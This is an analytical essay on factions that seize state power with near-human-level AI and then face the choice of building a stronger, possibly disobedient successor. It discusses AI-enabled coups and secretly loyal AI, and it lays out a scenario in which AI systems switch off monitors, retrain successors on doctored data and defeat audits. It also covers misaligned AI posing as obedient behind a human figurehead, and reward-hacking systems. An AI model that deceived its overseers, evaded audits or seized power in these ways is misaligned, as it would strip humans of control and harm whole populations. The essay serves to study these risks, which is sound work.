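# The Seize-Then-Scale Problem for Factions That Take Power with Early AI

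## The problem and the terms it needs

The seize-then-scale problem concerns small groups that take political power with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) and must then decide what to do about stronger AI. Researchers who study the concentration of power ask how a few people could use obedient AI to rule a country, while AI alignment researchers ask whether anyone can make very capable AI obedient. Few writers have put the two questions together, so reasoning about the combined problem relies partly on published work about its parts and partly on worked illustrations, such as the case that follows.

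Suppose a head of government and four executives of the country's leading AI company take control of the state, ignoring the courts and cancelling the next election. They are a *faction*, meaning a small group or a single person that seizes power with the help of AI. The *seizure* is their illegitimate takeover of the state, though a faction could also seize a larger territory. The AI they used is *near-human-level*, meaning it matches skilled people at most work useful for taking power and surpasses them at some of it, but does not far exceed them overall. It obeyed the faction throughout. During the *consolidation* that follows, the faction makes its rule secure, for instance by replacing officials and commanders it distrusts. A year after the seizure, the company's engineers report that they can train a *successor*, an AI system clearly more capable than the one the faction used. They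 expect it to outdo every human expert in science, strategy and engineering, but they are less sure that it will follow orders.

A year is a guess, but it has some basis. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, into how much the AI company Anthropic's own models speed up its research. Cotra thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest pace of progress it sustained before AI contributed much. She noted that if the acceleration compounds, what she called a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) within a year. A regime that has just frightened off half its engineers could well be slower.

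The faction can build the successor now, build it after some years of safety work, or never build it and rule with the AI it has. To keep to the last choice, it needs a *freeze*, a lasting, enforced limit on how capable AI may become that binds the regime's own projects as well as others'. Capping the number of chips would not be enough, because of *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same AI capability with less computing power. A data centre too small to train the successor this year may be large enough in five years.

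Which of these courses the faction is likely to take, and how it ends, depends on whether it must build a successor AI to keep power, whether it could freeze capability if it wanted to, and whether it would put enough *safety effort* into the successor. Safety effort is the time and money a developer spends, and the capability it gives up, to make a system safe before using it. The answers affect one another. A ruler who cannot freeze capability and cannot hold power for long with the present AI has little room for safety effort, however cautious by temperament.

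If the successor obeys, the result is a *human takeover*, lasting control of a society by a few people. If it does not, the result may be an *AI takeover*, lasting control by AI systems acting on their own goals, and the faction loses its power along with everyone else. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists two complaints about this distinction that its author had heard. The first is that most takeovers will involve both human and AI power-seeking, so nobody will be able to tell them apart at the time. This fairly describes the year after the seizure in the case above. The second is that most of the value of the future is lost either way, even if it becomes clear who is in charge. That may be right for the public, but it is wrong for the ruler, who decides whether to build the successor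 and for whom the two outcomes are total victory and total defeat.

### Why alignment may get harder as AI gets stronger

*Alignment* here means that an AI system reliably pursues what its controllers intend. Those controllers may be a faction, so an AI that faithfully helps five people oppress a country counts as aligned. The word is often used more broadly. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) remarks that it has come to cover many ways of making AI behaviour good for society. He sets that meaning aside for a narrower worry, which he splits into two claims: superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do so once they can.

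Carlsmith's split between motives and options helps show how the AI that took the country differs from its successor. The first AI, which is near human level, may have bad motives, but it probably lacks the option of permanently overpowering people. Its successor may have that option. If it does, whether it overpowers people will depend on its motives, and the people in charge have two reasons to expect trouble in getting those right.

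When a faction moves from near-human-level AI to a far more capable successor, it loses the ability to check the AI's work. If the near-human-level AI writes control software for the national power grid, a skilled engineer can read the code, run it on a test network and notice a function that doesn't belong there. The engineer will miss some things, but a second engineer will miss different ones, so the AI cannot count on getting a flaw past both. If the successor proposes a new grid, and new chips to run it, the design may rest on principles that nobody in the country could have invented and few can follow. The engineers can confirm that the grid delivers power, but they cannot tell whether the design contains a flaw that will matter in three years. The same problem affects training. Developers shape an AI system in part by rewarding outputs they judge to be good, and when they can no longer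 judge reliably, they reward whatever looks good to them, including skilful deception.

The other reason is that errors become irreversible. When a weaker system misbehaves, its developers switch it off, work out what went wrong and train it again. If a system can overpower its controllers, the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again. Developers also cannot rehearse this situation, because a test in which the AI has no real chance of taking power differs from a situation in which it does. *Hard alignment* is the task of aligning AI so capable that people can no longer check its work well or stop it if it turns against them.

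Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long pessimistic about alignment, think this stage would arrive soon after human-level AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has no ceiling at the human level and that computers tend to pass that level quickly. Its best example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general AI progressed like that, people and AI would be near-equals only briefly, checking would work only during that period, and a faction could infer little about the successor from its good experience with an obedient AI. Go favours this argument, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while running a ministry or a research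 programme gives slower and less clear feedback.

Some researchers expect no sharp rise in difficulty. They think capability grows in steps, each generation of AI helps people check the next, and methods for catching misbehaviour improve alongside the systems themselves. Present models give this view some support, as even worried researchers concede. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after full reflection and what a median human would want, he thought it would be a close call. He is still very worried about future systems, and he used a graph by his colleague Chris Olah to show how widely the possible levels of difficulty range. Both sides therefore agree that today's models behave well, but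 they dispute how far this will carry over to systems that nobody can check, and evidence from present models cannot settle that dispute.

The dispute matters because, if keeping AI obedient gets only gradually harder as AI becomes more capable, a faction with obedient AI can expect an obedient successor with moderate care. The seize-then-scale problem then reduces to the older problem of tyranny, except that the tyrants have better tools.

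### AI-enabled coups

The fullest published treatment of the seizure itself is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar; Forethought is a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI. The authors start from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out policy, and workers have to turn up, and the possibility that they will refuse has restrained rulers throughout history. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which advanced AI could remove the restraint:

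- *Singular loyalty.* AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and answer openly to one leader. A leader might obtain this through existing authority, for instance as formal head of the armed forces during a crisis.
- *Secret loyalty.* AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, much as a spy does. The authors think the head of a leading AI project is the person best placed to arrange it.
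- *Exclusive access.* A few people have AI for strategy, weapons development and cyber operations that nobody else can match, because there are few leading projects and few people inside each with full access.

These factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access can get expert help in making other systems loyal, and secretly loyal systems can hide their capabilities from everyone else. The paper suggests that once one generation of AI is secretly loyal to a person, that person can instruct it to make the next generation loyal too, and so on up to the systems that armies use. The faction in the case above would be relying on the same process to get a loyal successor. The process works only if each generation is both able and willing to align the next, and either condition could fail at the step to a system that humans can't check.

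Forethought says that its analysis makes no strong assumption about whether people can align AI. People might even stage a successful coup with AI that only pretends to obey, then lose power to that AI, so an AI's obedience during a coup doesn't prove that it is loyal. Nearly all the rest of the argument is about how people would gain power, and little of it is about how they would survive the next generation of AI.

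Forethought focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in the domains critical for seizing political control, including strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber offence, and that can do physical work through robots. It describes this as far beyond the AI of April 2025. It is also beyond near-human-level AI as defined above, which matches skilled people and beats them only in some areas. Forethought does not try to show that near-human-level AI would be enough for a seizure, but one of its calculations still applies, because it depends more on the number of workers than on their brilliance. If AI by 2030 needs about as much computation as a human brain does, a leading project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent system. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so each copy does the work of about five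 people, and the total is equivalent to between 5 and 50 billion workers. Even if that is a hundred times too high, five people would command the equivalent of at least 50 million workers. This estimate covers only labour, and a coup also takes access, nerve and luck.

The seize-then-scale problem therefore depends on the order of two thresholds: the capability at which a seizure becomes feasible, and the capability at which alignment becomes hard. If the seizure threshold is lower, a faction can take power with AI that it can still check, and faces hard alignment only afterwards. If the seizure threshold is higher, anyone who stages a coup with AI has either already solved hard alignment or not noticed that the AI is only pretending to be aligned. Nobody has measured either threshold. If AI progress is very fast, AI may cross both within weeks, which would leave the faction almost no time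 to choose.

Today's systems fall short of the near-human level in some respects and exceed it in others. METR usually measures AI capability by the *time horizon*, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's evaluations of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and the November 2026 update shows some abilities still growing exponentially. The models' judgment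 lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Fithian also calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

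### The 23 per cent estimate and what it leaves out

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people come to control humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company, as in the case above. The autocrat already holds a state, so they would be seizing territory beyond it. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company are less likely, at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because such a leader has to get past a government that can see the danger and has the means to stop it. All these numbers have wide ranges. They combine one person's gut estimates with a simple model,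 whose inputs are finer-grained gut estimates.

The 23 per cent estimate also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. It is therefore not the overall chance of a human takeover. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, takeovers under those assumptions contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall chance. The estimate does not cover takeovers that happen when either assumption fails.

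Much of the seize-then-scale problem lies in that other half. If the faction never builds the successor and its freeze outlasts the century, superintelligence does not arrive and the first assumption fails. If the faction builds the successor and loses control of it, the second assumption fails. The estimate covers only a faction that eventually builds an obedient superintelligence, and that faction no longer has the problem. Setting alignment aside is a reasonable way to study tyranny on its own, and the LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* starts from the same supposition as nonplus. But the supposition treats alignment as a single problem that people either have or have not solved, while the faction's engineers have solved it for one system and do not know whether they have solved it for the next.

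### National and global regimes

The faction's prospects depend largely on how much of the world's AI it controls. A *national regime* is a faction that controls one country while foreign AI projects continue. A *global regime* controls all significant AI development in the world. It need not govern every country directly, as long as nobody outside its control can train a significant system.

The difference affects all three of the faction's questions. A national regime may have to build because foreigners are building, whereas a global regime has no outside competitor and would build only for its own reasons. A national regime can halt its own projects, but a freeze also requires foreign governments to agree or give way. It also has less time to be careful. Cotra (2026), writing about companies in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that a tighter race leaves less slack for alignment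 work, and that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can become a vast gap in capability. A government that pauses for a year to test its successor might fall behind by that much.

A first seizure would most likely produce a national regime, like the one in the opening case. 80,000 Hours points out that no country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income, so even a faction that took the richest state would begin with most of the world economy outside its control. Forethought warns that very rapid AI development could make one country so dominant that the leaders of a coup there would effectively control the rest of the world. That dominance would have to come from AI well beyond the system the faction used to seize its first country. A national regime that wants to be free of rivals, as a global regime would be, may therefore have to build this successor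 without the time that global control would have given it to make the successor safe.

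## What a successful seizure shows about the AI's alignment

The faction in the opening case has an obvious reason to expect its next AI to obey, since the last one did. Suppose the AI had access to the ministries and the army's networks for several days while nobody was clearly in charge, and that five people controlled the country afterward. How much this should reassure the faction depends on what a disobedient AI would have done in the same position.

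Researchers argued about this in the comments under Forethought's 2025 announcement of its report on AI-enabled coups. Forethought had argued in the announcement that coup prevention deserves more work even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. One commenter objected that a human takeover might pre-empt an AI takeover, in which case it could be the best outcome to hope for. Finnveden, a co-author of the report and an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, partly agreed. He wrote that the expected remaining risk of AI takeover would be "much lower" once a coup had happened.

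Finnveden gave two reasons. First, a coup ends the race between AI developers inside the country, which removes some of the pressure to cut corners. Second, after a successful coup, an AI capable of taking over a country has done so on someone's instructions and handed that person the power, which suggests to him that alignment is working.

He also argued that plotters can't easily supervise their AI. A developer that distrusts its AI can have staff read the logs, approve risky actions and shut the system down. But most people oppose what plotters are doing, and any engineer they ask to watch the AI may report them, so they have to trust the AI. A coup attempt therefore gives a misaligned AI an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself, and good behaviour during one is stronger evidence of alignment than good behaviour under supervision.

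### Three objections

A commenter objected to Finnveden that the coup leaves the international race running, and expected competition to stay reckless. Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable by the time a coup is possible. He argued that if the country has a big lead, its new rulers could probably soon end the foreign race, and that people who have overthrown their own government are unlikely to hold back abroad. He conceded that this fails if the race is tight. A faction with only near-human-level AI would also probably need the successor to end the foreign race, so it would run the risk that ending the race was supposed to reduce.

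The same commenter doubted that the AI's obedience shows much about its alignment. If misaligned AI found it convenient to take the United States through humans, it would have no clear reason to stop using them as soon as the coup succeeded. It might keep its human leader for years while it gathers power. Another commenter in the thread compared this to the conquistadors' divide-and-rule methods, since misaligned AI offers ambitious people a chance to increase their own power and gains influence each time one of them accepts.

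Finnveden thought this was partly a question of definition. Suppose the AI is almost certain to end up in control, and is using a leader who believes himself in charge because that is convenient for international politics. Finnveden's claim that a genuine human takeover leaves little risk of AI takeover holds if this case counts as an AI takeover, but fails if it counts as a human one. In this report, takeover means lasting control, so the case is an AI takeover that nobody has noticed yet. Finnveden's claim therefore holds, but it doesn't help the ruler, who cannot tell which kind of takeover he has led.

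The figurehead objection is strongest when the AI is fairly weak. A near-human-level AI that wanted the country for itself would still need soldiers, power-station crews and foreign governments to cooperate, and they would cooperate much more readily with a president than with a computer program. Such a system gives up little by handing over a country it could not have held. Finnveden's argument about unsupervised plotters works best if the AI could have kept what it took, which is quite possibly not the case in the seize-then-scale problem.

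The last objection is that a successful coup suggests widespread negligence, since almost nobody wants a coup and governments and companies could take feasible steps to prevent one. Some of the neglected measures, such as information security and alignment audits (inspections that look for hidden goals in an AI system), would also have reduced the risk of AI takeover. The commenter considered this negligence much stronger evidence than the AI's obedience, and expected that in a world where someone can seize the United States, people have also failed at basic alignment work.

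*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives this objection some support. It argues that a sufficiently worried government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. A world that failed at the easier task probably didn't do well at the harder one. This inference is weaker than it looks, because customers will pay for obedient AI but nobody pays companies to restrain their own chief executives, so companies could neglect coup prevention and still work hard on alignment. The scenario's notes also point out that if alignment is so difficult that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, a chief executive's takeover becomes less likely, because the slowdown would bring officials into the company. A successful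 takeover by a chief executive is therefore slight evidence that alignment was fairly easy, or else that nobody noticed it was hard.

### The argument as a calculation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Nobody in the thread put numbers on the dispute, so the figures here are only illustrations. Let A mean that the AI is aligned with the faction, M that it is misaligned, and H that it hands over power after the seizure. Then

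P(A given H) = P(A) × P(H given A) / [P(A) × P(H given A) + P(M) × P(H given M)]

In Finnveden's case, half of all attempted seizures use aligned AI, which hands power to the faction 95 per cent of the time, since even a loyal system may fail. Misaligned AI does so 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 475 factions gain power with aligned AI and 100 with misaligned AI. About 83 per cent of the successful factions therefore have aligned AI, a large increase from 50 per cent of those that tried.

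If misaligned AI usually finds a human figurehead useful, it might hand over power 80 per cent of the time. Then 400 misaligned systems hand over power along with the 475 aligned ones. About 54 per cent of successful seizures involve aligned AI, so the faction has learned almost nothing about whether its own AI is aligned. If the objection about negligence is also right, and the chance of alignment in a world that allows coups was only 30 per cent before the seizure, it is about 34 per cent after a successful one.

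| Chance that the AI was aligned, before the seizure | After it, if misaligned AI hands over power 20% of the time | If 80% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 54% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% | 34% | 30% |

The figurehead objection moves the answer to the right in the table, and the negligence objection moves it down. Moving right weakens the inference more, because the strength of the evidence depends only on how much more likely an aligned AI is to hand over power than a misaligned one. If the probabilities are 95 per cent for an aligned AI and 20 per cent for a misaligned one, the aligned AI is almost five times as likely to hand over power. If the second figure rises to 80 per cent, the aligned AI is only about 1.2 times as likely to do so, which is weak evidence whatever the starting belief.

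The calculation treats all misaligned AI as alike, which makes a successful seizure look more reassuring than it is. Many misaligned systems might not want power. One that hides its mistakes, or pursues high scores at the expense of what its developers wanted, could serve loyally through a coup. Suppose that of the 500 misaligned systems, 200 want power for themselves and hand it to the faction 20 per cent of the time, while 300 have other flaws and hand it over 95 per cent of the time, as aligned systems do. The successful seizures then include 475 aligned systems, 40 that want power and 285 with other flaws. The share that want power falls from 20 to 5 per cent, but the share with other flaws rises from 30 to about 36. So a successful seizure can be good evidence that the AI wasn't plotting to take power at the time, but no evidence that it lacks the other flaws, which would matter if the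 faction asked it to design its successor.

### A coup that looks the same either way

The AI Futures Project scenario shows how the outcome in the table's rightmost column could come about. It begins in July 2027 at a fictional company, OpenBrain, where an AI system called Agent-3 already does most of the research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. He discusses the problem with a version of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no record of the conversation, and he asks whether someone could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him. He lacks the expertise to do it himself and is afraid to ask his engineers.

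In August he goes ahead. On the pretext of a secret investigation into insider threats, he gets a few submissive employees to grant him the remaining access he needs to switch off monitors and logs. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's systems on a doctored dataset. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but is secretly loyal to the chief executive. The government sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but too late. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 and passes the loyalty on. Rival companies use their own AI to audit Agent-5, which detects the tests and defeats them. The President shuts down the rival projects and gives their computing power to OpenBrain. Agent-5 then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces, and the chief executive ends up as the power behind a ceremonial presidency. Members of AI Futures Project estimate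 a 2 to 20 per cent chance that, if no AI takeover happens, a chief executive uses AI to become dictator.

The plot needs two assumptions about alignment. Developers must be able to give AI the goals they intend, or the chief executive gains nothing by the retraining. They must also find it hard to assess what goals an AI has, or someone would catch him. The scenario acknowledges a tension between the two, since it is unclear how anyone can make sure an AI has the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. It describes belief in both assumptions as fairly common among people at frontier AI companies, though safety researchers there tend to be more pessimistic about the first. The scenario's writers think the first assumption may well be false.

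The two assumptions can both be true. Training might reliably produce the intended goals even though tests cannot confirm it, for instance because the AI recognises tests. But then the chief executive's confidence has to come from a general faith in training, which he can't check in his own case. Agent-3 did the retraining with the monitors off, for a man who could not follow the work. If it had given Agent-4 its own goals instead of his, it would have switched off the same monitors and told him that everything had gone well. Agent-4 and Agent-5 would then have served him just as attentively for years. According to the scenario's endnotes, loyal and treacherous AI would look "basically identical from the outside", and the chief executive may need to be "unreasonably confident" in the loyalty of his AI. In the calculation, misaligned AI is as likely as aligned AI to hand over power, so the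 successful coup should not change his estimate of whether his AI is aligned.

The writers hope this risk might deter people from trying. It probably would deter a careful person. But the chief executive in their story acts because he expects to lose control of the company if he waits, and he puts off deciding what to use the loyal AI for until he has it.

### From one system to its successor

The scenario stipulates that Agent-4 is "up to the task" of making Agent-5 loyal. A faction that has to build a successor can't assume that the successor will be loyal. Even if the seizure proved that the present AI is loyal, the proof would apply only to that system and, more weakly, to the methods that produced it.

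An aligned AI may still lack the skill to build an aligned successor. Suppose that after the seizure the faction is 83 per cent sure that its AI is aligned, up from 50 per cent before. Suppose also that an aligned system has a 60 per cent chance of producing an aligned successor, and a misaligned system has none. The seizure then raises the chance of an aligned successor from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent, so the faction has learned something useful. But even certainty that the present system is aligned would raise the figure only to 60 per cent, because the remaining risk comes from the difficulty of the task.

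Success with the present AI may raise the 60 per cent somewhat, since it shows that the developers' methods work at one level of capability. How much the figure should rise depends on whether alignment gets gradually or sharply harder beyond that level.

Finnveden doubted that successful supervision experiments would generalize to much stronger AI. In one experiment, non-experts helped by an AI assistant supervised a stronger model, which some readers took as a sign that each generation of AI could supervise the next. He thought this worked because people and AI were good at different things, and saw no reason for people to add so much once AI is broadly better than they are. He also suspected that the models relied on having learned from human writing how an expert who answers correctly sounds. That writing contains no examples of a superhuman expert who answers correctly, so the technique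 may stop working at the level where a faction would most need it.

The successor's training may also differ from its predecessor's. In the Forethought research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson expects developers to train future systems largely on automatically scored tasks such as software engineering and AI research. Such training rewards whatever makes a system productive, and it may produce different drives from those that made an earlier system pleasant and obedient.

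Finally, the coup may have made the next system harder to inspect. A commenter under the coups announcement listed things that people attempting a takeover would probably do. They might train AI to reason about how to hide its loyalties and pass alignment audits, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. A faction that took power with an AI trained this way has a system practiced at defeating the tests the faction now wants to use. If the faction asks that system to help test its successor, it is relying on the system not to use the same skill against it.

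### The argument that a human takeover is the lesser evil

The thread began with the claim that a human takeover may be welcome because it pre-empts an AI takeover. A commenter reasoned that if a human takeover loses 10 per cent of the future's value and an AI takeover loses nearly all of it, then making a human takeover more likely is good as long as the risk of AI takeover exceeds 10 per cent. The commenter added that this holds only if human takeovers replace AI takeovers and takeover-free futures in equal proportion.

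That threshold assumes that a human takeover removes the risk of AI takeover completely. A faction that still has to build a successor has not removed it. Let q be the risk of AI takeover without a seizure, and r the risk that remains after one. Count an AI takeover as a loss of 1 and a lasting human takeover as a loss of 0.1, and for simplicity assume that without a seizure no other group takes over. The expected loss without a seizure is q. With one it is r + 0.1(1 − r), because the faction keeps power whenever the AI does not take it. The seizure therefore lowers the expected loss only if

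r + 0.1(1 − r) < q, or equivalently r < (q − 0.1) / 0.9

If q is 30 per cent, r must be below about 22 per cent. If q is 10 per cent or less, no value of r is low enough. Suppose the faction in the earlier illustration, which has a 50 per cent chance of an aligned successor, builds that successor, and a misaligned successor always takes over. Then r is 50 per cent and the expected loss is 0.55, so the seizure is an improvement only if the world was already facing a risk of AI takeover above 55 per cent.

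Finnveden identified a subtler problem with what q and r describe. He thought that human takeovers would mostly replace futures in which nobody takes over. Suppose 100 countries look alike from outside. In 70 the AI is aligned and would never have taken over, and in 30 it is misaligned and would have. A faction attempts a coup in every country. It gets power in the first 70, but in the other 30 the AI keeps power for itself. The coups prevent no AI takeovers, and they raise the total loss from 30 to 37 because 70 countries that would have stayed free now have a dictator. But an observer who looks only at the 70 successful coups finds no remaining risk of AI takeover, compares this with the original 30 per cent, and wrongly concludes that the coups did a great deal of good.

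The good news about alignment cannot also count as a benefit of the coup, because the AI in those 70 countries was aligned before anyone used it to seize power. A seizure reduces the risk only if it changes what happens next, and the main candidate in this exchange is an end to the race. A national regime ends only the domestic part of it. As a commenter argued, the possibility of a human takeover may also make the race worse beforehand, since the winner stands to gain personal rule over everyone and the losers can expect total domination.

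Measures against coups do not necessarily reduce the risk of AI takeover as well. Finnveden warned that anyone who thinks human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover should look carefully at these measures' side effects. Governments might require alignment audits to guard against coups, which would help with both dangers, but other measures could increase the danger from AI. One commenter thought that most measures help with both, but that merging all frontier development into one project would probably make a human takeover more likely and a misaligned AI less likely. People who fear either outcome therefore have some reason to be cautious about that proposal.

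The lesser-evil argument also assumes that a human takeover would be one tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a figure that Forethought's announcement granted for the sake of argument. That figure is easy to doubt, and one commenter worried most about people outside the country that controls the AI, who would have no say over rulers whose control could be complete and permanent. The argument can fail even if a human takeover is much less bad than an AI takeover. If q is 30 per cent, it fails once a human takeover is 30 per cent as bad, even if the seizure eliminates the risk from AI entirely.

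Davidson goes further in the research note on human takeover, which Forethought presents as rough work, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He starts from the view that present AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers, however, can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good conduct.

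But we have to compare a person who would seize power with an AI that would, and Davidson accepts that this counts heavily against the AI. An AI takeover suggests that alignment failed, and since we know much less about AI values than about human ones, the failure could be bad. Still, he thinks a takeover is weaker evidence of bad values than it looks, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on its willingness to defer to people and respect the law, and only partly on its long-term goals. Developers might fail to instil deference and still give the AI fairly good values. He also doubts that AI would care about wholly alien things, because he expects people and AI to arrive at many of the same concepts.

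Seizing power is also a bad sign about a human ruler, because people willing to take over the world are more likely than average to be callous or self-obsessed. Some people are also sadistic or vengeful, which AI is less likely to be. A human ruler could make disastrous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, although Davidson notes that a ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. He also allows that someone with total power and unlimited wealth has less to gain by mistreating people, and might behave better once secure.

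The case is weakest in relying on the good behaviour of present systems, as Davidson recognises. Drives that come from automatically scored work, such as making steady progress or avoiding anything not strictly needed for the task, could lead an AI in charge of the world to fill the future with activity of almost no value to anyone. He still expects some training in kindness and honesty to have an effect. A faction's successor AI might get less of that training than he assumes, because its developers would be training it to serve a few people who had overthrown a government. If it escaped their control, it might keep whatever values that training had given it.

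## Whether the AI that took power is enough to keep it

A faction can avoid the risk of a disobedient successor AI by not building one, but only if its current AI can keep it in power. Keeping power is a different task from taking it. A seizure can be over in days and relies partly on surprise. Forethought's coup report notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could stop other forces from intervening. Everyone else only had to hesitate. After the seizure, the faction needs police to turn up and power stations to run every day for years, against opponents who have had time to think. It also has to survive the ruler's death and whatever foreign governments build in the meantime.

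The ways past dictators lost power suggest where the danger lies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik collected 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it. The table gives his counts. The right-hand column illustrates the work that might have saved each group.

| How the ruler fell | Number | Work that might have prevented it |
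|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed the ruler | 205 | Watching commanders, officials and allies, or doing without them |
| A popular uprising | 32 | Finding organisers early, and fielding police who will act |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Keeping the economy and public services running through strikes |
| Assassination | 20 | Guarding the ruler and vetting staff |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Matching foreign weapons, intelligence and cyber operations |

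These figures cover only rulers who fell, so they do not show how likely a ruler is to fall. But little in the right-hand column requires more than human intelligence. Secret police, bodyguards and accountants have done nearly all of it before, though unreliably. Near-human-level AI would provide more workers for these jobs and, if it is aligned, more loyal ones. The last row is the only one where the capability needed depends on how good somebody else's AI is.

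### Opponents at home

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. AI soldiers would remove the risk of such a refusal, as Forethought argues. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, adds that security forces can also restrain a government because they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to them or to the people they come from. Automation would weaken that restraint too.

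AI surveillance might also let a regime break up unrest before it grows, but every such system makes mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a calibration problem. If the regime sets a high bar for calling someone a risk, plotters get through, but if it sets a low bar, it flags innocent people and provokes a backlash.

Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million adults are plotting, and the system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 4,950 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so roughly one suspect in a hundred is guilty. An ordinary police force can't investigate half a million people properly, but a faction with near-human-level AI can assign a separate copy to each suspect for as long as it takes. Even after a hundredfold cut, Forethought's labour estimate gives the faction the equivalent of 50 million extra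 workers, and the investigations would use only a small share of that labour.

A regime that took power with AI still needs someone to enforce its orders in person. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance alone doesn't enforce orders, and that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. AI that excels at planning and hacking may be no use for arresting people. Forethought says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks, though it cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run and could cost less than 1 dollar once production scales up. Until robots can do the work, the regime needs human police, as every dictatorship so far has, and can use AI to watch them.

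None of this obviously requires a successor. Millions of copies of a near-human-level AI could work on better robots, and wider surveillance mostly takes more chips. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across different kinds of regime, found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, are not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI. A successor might do the same work better, but that adds little safety for a regime that can already suppress an uprising.

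### The faction's own members

Insiders are the larger danger because, Svolik argues, a dictator rarely has enough power to rule alone and must share it with allies. No court can enforce the arrangement, so the allies' only protection is their threat to replace him. If he gets away with enough small power grabs, the threat stops being credible and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat. Such rulers seldom fall to their inner circle. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

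The head of government and four executives in the opening case begin with a bargain of this kind, and what happens to it depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys only the head of government, he can do without the other four. Forethought warns that coup leaders could replace even their closest allies with AI. But the five could also set the AI to refuse any major order unless at least three of them approve. It would then be an independent enforcer of their bargain, which dictatorships have always lacked. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that groups with conflicting aims could jointly design AI to enforce a compromise between them. (The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.)

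Retraining the AI or building a successor reopens a compromise of this sort, because whoever supervises the training can try to make the new system answer to one person. Members who are content with the compromise therefore have a reason to oppose a successor, even if they expect it to be perfectly obedient.

Replacing people with AI would leave the ruler with fewer potential traitors, but an engineer with the right access could be as dangerous as a general used to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI-run militaries could make coups more likely, since a rival might take them over through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions that an insider has planted.

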